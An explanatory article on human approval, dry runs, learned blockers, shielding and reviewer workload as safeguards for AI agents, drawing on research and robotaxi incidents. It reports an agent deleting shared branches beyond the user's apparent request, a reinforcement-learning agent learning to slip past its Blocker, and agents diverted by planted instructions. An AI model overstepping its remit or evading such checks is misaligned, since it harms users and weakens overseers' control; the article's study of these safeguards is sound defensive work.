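# Human Approval and Simulated Trial Runs as Safeguards for AI Agents, and Their Limits

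## What are step approval and dry runs, and where did the idea come from?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Some of these actions do harm when they are wrong, and two safeguards are meant to prevent this harm. *Step approval* requires a person to accept an action before the agent's software carries it out. A *dry run* tests an action without its real effects, to see what it would do. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described forerunners of both in 2016 and explained why each would fall short. Companies have since built step approval into agents that write software, browse the web and handle office work.

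### The agent loop

A present-day agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. A program around the model turns some of that text into action. The model receives the user's request and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes a *tool call*, which is one action with its exact arguments. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the record. The model reads the updated record and proposes the next call, and so on until the task is finished.

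*Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives an example. An employee asks a human-resources assistant for three days off. The agent calls one tool to look up the employee's remaining leave, then a second tool to file the request, with the number of days and the start date as arguments. It doesn't ask the employee anything between the two calls. If the employee only wanted to know whether three days were possible, or mistyped the date, the request still goes into the database.

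A check fits between the proposal and its execution, when the exact arguments are known and nothing has happened yet. The surrounding program needs to do the checking, because a model instructed to ask first may still fail to ask. If the program holds the call until an answer arrives, the safeguard doesn't depend on the model following that instruction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states in the documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but don't change those rules.

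A refusal does not have to end the task either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

### One deletion, checked in two ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up old customer records. The agent looks at the database and proposes a command that would delete the records of every customer whose last order was before 2021.

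Under step approval, the program holds the command back and shows a reviewer an *approval prompt* with the proposed command and a choice between yes and no. The reviewer can use knowledge that isn't in the database. For example, the law might require the company to keep such records for ten years, or "old" might have meant the duplicates left over from a change of software. But the reviewer sees one line of code and has to work out its consequences without help.

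With a dry run, the program first executes the same command on a copy of the database and counts the rows before and after. The copy loses 31,000 customers, roughly as expected. It also loses 4,200 invoices, 60 of them unpaid, because the database is set up to delete a customer's invoices along with the customer. The text of the command doesn't show this. The copy is a *simulator*, the term for any stand-in for the real environment used in a dry run. Some simulators are far more elaborate than a copied database.

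A person or a rule, such as "stop if any table other than the customer table shrinks", still has to judge the result of a dry run. A row count also won't show whether the law requires keeping those rows. It makes sense to combine dry runs with step approval, so that the reviewer sees the command together with the 4,200 invoices it would delete.

These precautions are worthwhile because a deletion may be an *irreversible action*, one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. Whether it is depends on the setting as well as the command. If the company made a backup last night, somebody can restore the invoices in an afternoon; without a backup, they are gone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) graded the harm that agents did in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, and the scores show how much the setting matters. Overwriting a scratch file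 on the user's own machine scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database, the one a business runs on, scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Anthropic has recorded an incident inside the company that is close to the invented case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. An approval prompt would have given the user a chance to object. A dry run would have listed the branches to be deleted, which helps only if somebody who knows what the request meant reads the list.

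### The 2016 proposals and their limits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses the two ideas together. It concerns a different kind of agent, one that learns by trial and error and so must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not yet understand. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

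When a machine can fail in only a few ways, designers can hard-code protections. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that takes over near the ground and makes it climb. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where nobody can list all the possible failures in advance, and they discussed several more general approaches.

One was simulated exploration, in which the agent makes its mistakes in a simulator, where they are less likely to be catastrophic. They cautioned that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators can't perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more conservatively in the real world.

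Another was human oversight, in which the agent checks potentially unsafe actions with a person. They noted that the agent may need to take too many actions for this to be practical, or take them too fast for people to judge. They added that for oversight to work, the agent must be a good judge of which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for the answer.

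The passage on human oversight applies almost unchanged to today's agents. The passage on simulation fits less well, because simulated exploration means learning in a simulator ahead of time, whereas a dry run tests one action the agent is about to take. Two other entries in the same list are closer to a dry run. Under bounded exploration, the agent may act freely within a region where even its worst action does limited or recoverable harm, and designers with a model of the environment can predict whether an action would leave that region. Under trusted policy oversight, the agent may take an action only if a second controller, which the designers already trust, predicts that it could recover from the action. For example, an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time. Both approaches need a model of the environment to make these predictions, so they share the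 simulator's weakness.

Ten years later, the second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It favours human decisions at chosen points, and cites a Singaporean government framework that lists four occasions for requiring approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set.

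*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses fatal car crashes to identify a gap in the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues worried about people who could not keep up, but in these crashes a person was in place and able to intervene, and the safeguard still failed. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. In a 2016 crash in Florida, the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot could have overridden the system and did not. Raji and Dobbe attribute both crashes mainly to how people engaged with the safety feature rather than to a technical fault in it. The comparison is loose, since an approver answers discrete questions rather than supervising continuously as a driver does, but the crashes are a reason not to assume that a human check is effective merely because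 it exists.

### How agent products use approval

In the simplest arrangement, an agent asks for approval before every action of a certain kind. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, ChatGPT's workspace agents, which operate inside a company's own apps, need a person's approval for any action that writes data, unless the agent's author changes the setting. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, was more selective. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions and refusal of high-risk tasks. Bengio and colleagues also describe its "watch mode", which requires the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

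A yes-or-no prompt doesn't let the reviewer correct an action that is nearly right. AWS therefore offers builders two mechanisms. With *user confirmation*, the employee in the leave example sees the proposed dates and presses Confirm or Reject, and the agent then proceeds. With *return of control*, the agent prepares the call and passes it to the surrounding application, which shows the employee a form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date before the application files the request. However, edits can introduce errors after the agent has checked the request. If the agent checks a request for three days against a balance of five and the employee then changes it to 100 days, only the application's own validation can catch the error. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. An agent can also hand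 control back so that the user performs a step. According to OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses when a task requires a login and asks the user to take over the browser.

Few people want to approve every file an agent reads, so products keep lists of actions that don't need approval. Claude Code's built-in list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add their own rules. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its programming agent, Codex, can be set to ask before running any command outside a trusted set.

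Such lists are only as safe as their broadest entry. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, meaning an instruction typed to the operating system. Another 43% had a rule that allowed everything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises builders to tie each standing approval to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, and never to grant one for a whole type of operation.

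Codex can also decide whether to ask for approval based on where an action takes effect. In its default mode, it reads files, edits within a designated folder and runs local commands there, without network access. It asks only when an action would cross this boundary, called the *sandbox*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use: 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the remaining 720 would each have interrupted a person. Unlike in a simulator, an agent's actions in a sandbox affect real files, and the sandbox only limits how far the damage can spread.

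Claude Code packages these choices as modes, which the user can change during a session. Anthropic's *Permission modes* covers six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mainly reading and searching | A person answers a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | A person answers a prompt |
| Plan | Research for a plan | Edits normally wait until a person approves the plan |
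| Auto | Whatever the rules or a second model allow | The program blocks them, and the agent tries another way or asks |
| Don't ask | Whatever the rules allow in advance | The program refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few especially dangerous actions still bring up a prompt |

The name "Accept edits" can mislead, because the mode also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Codex's counterpart, Full Access, removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

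Companies are moving away from asking users to approve each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made review by a second model the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans, noting that users approve nearly every prompt anyway. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Companies increasingly reserve human approval for actions that cost money, expose private information or are hard to undo.

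OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, deleting a record, changing security settings and making a purchase among the actions that may need the extra review. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announced a way for agents to pay, advertises a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time.

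## Under what conditions does checking every action first prevent harm?

Checking every action first prevents harm if the agent can affect the world only through its tool calls, every call waits for a check, and the check stops every call that would do harm. These conditions are enough whatever is wrong with the agent, whether it misunderstood the task, learned a bad goal, or picked up instructions that a stranger planted in a web page. The approach is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the model or predict what it will propose next, neither of which anyone can do reliably.

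Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, turns a version of this argument into a theorem. It assumes a check that makes no errors, knows which actions the agent has already carried out, and decides on each new action before it takes effect. Such a check can enforce any rule whose violation always happens at a definite step, as long as a program can tell at each step whether the rule still holds. For example, it can enforce a limit of $1,000 a day per recipient by keeping a running total for each one and blocking any transfer that would go over. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually get a confirmation. When the payment comes up, the agent hasn't broken the rule yet, and if the confirmation never follows, the money has already left. Blocking payments as a precaution would also block the ones that the agent would have confirmed. Even a perfect check can therefore only stop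 harmful actions, not make an agent do something it ought to do.

In practice, the argument needs five things to be true:

- Every action goes through the check. A standing permission to run any Python program already breaks this condition.
- The environment waits for the answer. A database does. A moving car doesn't.
- The danger shows in the single action under review. Twenty small transfers can empty an account although each one looks harmless. The check then needs a memory of earlier actions or a forecast of later ones.
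- The checker can recognise the danger. Whether a transfer exceeds a limit is arithmetic, but whether an email contains personal information is a judgement, and any real checker will sometimes get it wrong.
- Something safe remains to be done after a refusal. Not sending an email is usually safe, while not steering a car isn't. And a string of safe refusals may never add up to a finished task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even where enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

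A check can also look effective because it blocks most actions. Ray had a small language model approve or block each tool call an agent made in 949 test runs, in which outsiders had planted instructions meant to divert the agent. Successful diversions fell from 45 to 4, but the model blocked 78% of the calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### How a miss rate turns into harm

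Describing a checker therefore requires two numbers. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it stops.

Suppose an agent proposes N actions, each has probability q of being dangerous, and the check misses a dangerous action with probability m. The chance that any given action is both dangerous and missed is qm, so on average Nqm dangerous actions get through. If the actions are independent, the chance that no dangerous action gets through is (1 − qm)^N.

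Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and a checker misses 10% of the dangerous ones. On average, the agent proposes ten dangerous actions and one gets through. The chance of completing all 10,000 without harm is about 37%, so harm is more likely than not even with the checker.

| Miss rate | Harmful actions expected in 10,000 | Chance of none | Harmful actions expected in 100,000 | Chance of none |
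|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 37% | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

False alarms also matter when dangerous actions are this rare. With a 5% false alarm rate, the same checker would stop about 500 harmless actions to catch nine dangerous ones.

The formula for the chance of no harmful actions requires the checker's errors to be independent, a condition Ray also states for an equivalent formula, but the formula for the expected number holds either way. Suppose the ten dangerous actions are identical, so that a checker who misses one misses them all. The expected number of harmful actions is still one, but there is now a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of ten harmful actions. Whether this is better than independent errors depends on whether the tenth action does as much damage as the first.

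The values of q and m also change once the check starts to intervene, because a blocked agent will often try something else. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them and that a checker would score equally well. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Testing a checker on recorded logs can't distinguish the two systems. The effect also appeared in practice. In 389 paired runs with a somewhat larger model as the checker, 29 diversions succeeded only without the check, and 22 succeeded only with it.

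Estimating m also requires enough dangerous examples. Ray tried to set thresholds for 23 models so that each would provably let through at most 5% of dangerous requests, but for every model the procedure blocked everything. The sample was too small for any other result. With n dangerous examples, this method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so certifying 5% takes at least 19, and Ray had only 35 and used half of them at a time. Certifying 0.1%, the rate in the bottom row of the table, takes at least 999.

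### Why two checks are rarely twice as good

Using two checks, such as a dry run and then a person, can lower the miss rate. The combined miss rate is the simulator's miss rate times the person's miss rate on the actions that the simulator missed. Suppose the simulator and the person each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Multiplying the two rates to get 1% is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to miss a dangerous action whether or not the simulator missed it. If nobody knows how the errors relate, Ray's bounds allow anything from zero up to the lower of the two miss rates. The upper bound here is 10%, in which case the second check adds nothing.

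Errors can coincide because some dangers are hard for everybody to see, and also because people rely on the first check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured its effect when the output is wrong, in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, first unaided and later with invented results presented as the output of an AI program. For four X-rays that showed cancer, the invented result was "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers unaided, and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false result, depending on how the experimenters presented it.

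These numbers are rough because they come from only five radiologists and four such images. To apply them to the formula, suppose a simulator misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a reviewer misses 2.7% when working alone but 33% after a false all-clear. Multiplying the separate miss rates gives 0.27%, but the actual combined rate is 10% times 33%, or 3.3%. That is about twelve times as high, and slightly worse than the reviewer's 2.7% without a simulator.

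Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

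Replacing the person with a second AI model doesn't restore independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 15, on the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If two checkers each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their misses had that correlation, 3.25% of dangerous actions would pass both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Pairing models from different families lowers the correlation somewhat.

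This complicates the advice to show a reviewer the result of a dry run. A reviewer who learns that a command will delete 4,200 invoices still has to judge whether it should, but may assume that judgment has already been made if shown the word "safe." Based on radiology, my guess is that showing facts is better, but this isn't settled.

### A person blocks, and a classifier copies the person

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on human blocking. It tested whether an agent could learn by trial and error without a single catastrophe if a person stopped each catastrophic action before it took effect. The agents learned three Atari games, and the researchers chose certain outcomes in each to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive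 barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote that chases it.

Two researchers acted as overseers, slowing the game down and watching every frame for about four hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each frame, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it. The researchers used this record to train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to copy the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold to favor blocking harmless actions over missing catastrophic ones. The Blocker then took over from the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

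Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths fiftyfold but did not eliminate them, as the rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

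In Road Runner, an agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed to stop this because the position looked unlike the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting the overseers' labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

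I think this part of the experiment is the most instructive for the formula above, which treats m as a constant. If an agent gains from getting past the check and keeps learning, it will drift towards actions the check misses. A miss rate measured on its earlier behaviour is then a poor guide to its later behaviour.

The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. The block therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

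#### The price of the labels

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time that such a scheme needs:

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophic one) × (catastrophic examples needed)

In Pong, collecting 120 catastrophic examples to teach a classifier to recognise the bottom of the screen took 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. There was one catastrophe in every 166 observations because the agent was still a beginner and kept trying the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid that move, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

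The middle number is 1/q in the earlier notation, so the better an agent already behaves, the longer a person must watch it to collect examples for training its checker. At q = 0.1%, this would take about 27 hours using the Pong figures. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

### Learned blockers since 2017

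To make catastrophic examples less rare, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, started some of their simulated agents next to the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so the agents kept running into it. Labelling took three to five hours per task. This works well when collisions are harmless, but in that case no safeguard against them is needed.

Xu and colleagues' more important change was to check several steps ahead. Saunders and colleagues had deliberately chosen catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, but many catastrophes can't be averted so late. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the loss. Xu and colleagues therefore added a *world model*, which learns to predict the environment's next state from its present state and a proposed action. Before each real action, the software uses this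 model to simulate the agent's behaviour for several steps, and a learned Blocker evaluates the predicted states. In one task, a sliding puck needs several steps to brake. A 2017-style blocker, which evaluates only the present action, failed there, although it worked with a puck that could stop at once. The version with foresight came close to zero catastrophes with both pucks. With a simulated robot arm and a four-legged walker, it reduced catastrophes but didn't get as close to zero.

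A Blocker's accuracy also depends on which agent supplies its training data. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tested a Blocker in a small grid world and found it was on average 20% more accurate when its examples came from an agent that plans with a model of its environment.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people judge behaviour simulated by a world model rather than real actions. People first spent 160 person-hours exploring a 3D arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained the world model on the recordings. People spent another 10 person-hours rating video clips generated by the model, including clips of dangerous behaviour that no agent had to carry out. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls from the arena's edge than standard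 training, counting the human explorers' falls, which made up most of the method's total.

The newest work is on real robots. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let software decide when to take control from a robot arm that was still learning, and when to hand it back. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% under an older method that relies on an operator. But a person could still override the robot. The study measured how often the tasks succeeded and how much people had to help, but it didn't count catastrophes, so it doesn't show whether software that has learned when to intervene can be trusted to prevent all of them.

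### Shielding

A learned Blocker generalises from examples, and its gaps show up only when an agent finds them. *Shielding* instead uses a written rule and a formal model of the environment to calculate which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops this method for agents that learn by trial and error, and illustrates it with a water tank.

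The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. These facts form the *abstraction*, a coarse description of everything the tank might do. The software treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the abstraction permits. It finds every state from which the controller can keep the tank safe forever, and the shield forbids any action that could lead out of that set. For example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing drains.

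The calculation meets two of the five conditions. It looks ahead, so it can make a car brake well before a cliff. It also permits only states in which the agent has at least one safe action. In tests with grid-world robots, a simulated car and a submarine game, the shielded agents broke none of the rules and usually learned at least as fast as unshielded agents.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that a shielded agent cannot break the rule until the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. Suppose a plumber fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second. At 93 litres the shield still permits the valve to open, 9 litres flow in, and the tank overflows. The proof remains correct, but it assumes the weaker pump. A cautious designer could allow for an inflow of up to 5 litres a second, but the valve would then have to stay shut above 84 litres, and the agent would lose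 the use of part of the tank. In general, the environment is less likely to depart from a looser model, but the shield will block more actions that would have been safe.

Current tools automate much of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the formal model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions above a threshold the user picks, such as 1% or 0.1%. It does this for small grid worlds, which are themselves programs, so an accurate model is readily available. The behaviour of a company's customers and suppliers is harder to model accurately because there is no source code to work from.

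For agents that use tools, checking every action first works best when the rules concern the tool calls themselves. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks the order of tool calls against formal rules while the model is still writing the next call. The order is recorded, so it needs no interpretation. Rules about what a message or a search result means are harder to enforce. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a second language model to translate the task description and the tools' outputs into formal events, and fixed logic then determines what to block. If that model mislabels an output, the logic will apply its rules correctly to a false premise, so the model's miss rate carries over to the shield.

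## How many actions can one person check?

Even a reviewer who never misses a dangerous action can answer only a limited number of requests an hour. The labour formula from the 2017 Atari experiment counts the hours needed to collect training examples, after which the person can leave, but under step approval the person has to keep up with the agent for as long as it works. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate of when a reviewer will fall behind.

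### The reviewer as a queue

The *arrival rate* is the number of requests that come in per hour. The *service rate* is the number a reviewer could answer per hour if another request were always waiting, so it equals one hour divided by the average review time. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, or the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. In the simplest model, the mean time from a request to its answer, including the review itself, is:

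mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose a review takes 33 seconds on average, a figure from an experiment on approval prompts. One reviewer can then handle 3,600/33, or about 109.1, requests an hour. If agents send 100 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 92% of the time. The average time to an answer, including the review itself, is 1/(109.1 − 100) hours, or about 6.6 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to an answer |
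|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 1 minute |
| 76 | 70% | 1.8 minutes |
| 100 | 92% | 6.6 minutes |
| 105 | 96% | 15 minutes |
| 108 | 99% | 55 minutes |
| 110 or more | over 100% | grows without limit |

The delay rises so steeply near the limit because requests arrive irregularly. A reviewer can't use quiet periods to answer requests that haven't arrived, and after a burst there is little spare time to clear the backlog. Above 109 requests an hour, the backlog never clears. At 120, it grows by about 11 an hour, so 87 requests are waiting after an eight-hour day, and clearing them would take another 48 minutes even if no more arrived.

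The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. It also assumes a single reviewer who takes requests in order and never takes a break. Different assumptions give quite different results. If every review took exactly 33 seconds, the mean wait for an answer at 100 requests an hour would be 3.6 minutes instead of 6.6. Two reviewers sharing a queue of 200 requests an hour would answer in 3.4 minutes on average, because either could take the next request. But both would need to know enough about every agent's task, and somebody using a personal agent usually has no such colleague.

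The review time may not stay at 33 seconds. A reviewer can clear a backlog by reading less carefully, but this raises the miss rate.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

For a person with only a few agents, the model is too gloomy in one respect. An agent that stops for an answer sends no further requests until it gets one, so the queue can't be longer than the number of agents. Overload then takes the form of idle agents. Researchers who study people supervising several robots call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*, and a common formula for it is:

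fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT is the *neglect time*, how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is the *interaction time*, how long a person needs to get the robot going again. While one robot runs unattended, the person has time to deal with NT/IT others, so the fan-out is NT/IT + 1. If an agent works for five minutes between 33-second reviews, the fan-out is 300/33 + 1, or about ten.

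This is the best case, in which the ten agents take turns perfectly. If working periods and review times vary randomly, as in the queue model, an average of 2.5 of the ten agents are stopped at any moment, even though the reviewer has nothing to do 17% of the time.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested a closely related formula, which divides a robot's *activity time* by the interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anybody is watching it. A car is active for as long as somebody steers it but can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is 1. In the experiments, groups of eight people raced for prize money, each steering up to 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. Fan-out, measured as the average number of robots in motion, was 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 with robots that could plan a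 way around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, fan-out with the planning robots was 9.1.

When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, because a faster robot hits its next obstacle sooner. The players could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time. The same should hold for an agent that gets a faster model but still needs approval for the same actions, because it will reach the next prompt sooner while the person reads no faster.

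Interaction time also includes more than giving the answer. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a similar load on people who approve agents' actions. Approvers must keep track of an agent's plan, current state and earlier actions while the agent produces new material faster than they can meaningfully review it. Someone who switches between several agents may therefore need far more than 33 seconds per request.

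Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a military mission. The average time lost in queues was 35 seconds, while the average time lost to unnoticed problems was 264 seconds. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

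One kind of software help highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but under a heavy workload the operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough. An approval prompt also alerts the user, while a drone can drift off course without any alert. Still, the user can miss a prompt hidden behind other windows. If the user in the earlier example takes two minutes on average to notice a prompt, the corrected formula gives a fan-out of three instead of ten. This estimate is cautious because the formula counts a vehicle's waiting time as the operator's time, even though the operator may be helping another vehicle during the wait.

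Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 33 seconds a review, a 70% ceiling would put the sensible limit at about 76 requests an hour rather than 109.

Trust also affects fan-out. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out. They also found that the wider the gap between how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person believes it can, the further actual fan-out falls below its potential. Similarly, in Olsen and Wood's earlier recordings, players often gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A user who watches every step of a reliable agent likewise has no time left for a second one.

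### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already rely on a few people to answer questions from many machines. When it is unclear how one of Waymo's cars should proceed, the car can send a question to a remote worker, whose advice its software may use or reject. The workers don't monitor the cars between requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

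That is about 43 cars per person. For a fan-out of 43, a car must be able to drive on its own for 42 times as long as an interaction takes, for example 21 minutes between half-minute interactions. The requirement could be lower, since some cars will be parked at any given time. But the 70 people include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer are free for routine questions.

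Outsiders can't work out how close this is to the limit, because companies don't disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for that rate while preparing *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all seven refused to give it.

Round-the-clock cover also takes several people per seat. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Interiano says that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so keeping one seat occupied for all 168 hours takes four employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

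On 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sent its remote staff more requests than they could handle. A power failure had hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars operated without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service.

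Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though dark traffic lights did not cause all of them. San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently counting stops as cars. Its summary of a public hearing also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

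The simple queue formula works poorly for such an evening because it treats requests as independent, whereas here a single power failure prompted many cars to send the same request within an hour. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first to get the rest moving. Similarly, if hundreds of a company's agents depend on the same database and it fails, they may all request permission to try a workaround at once.

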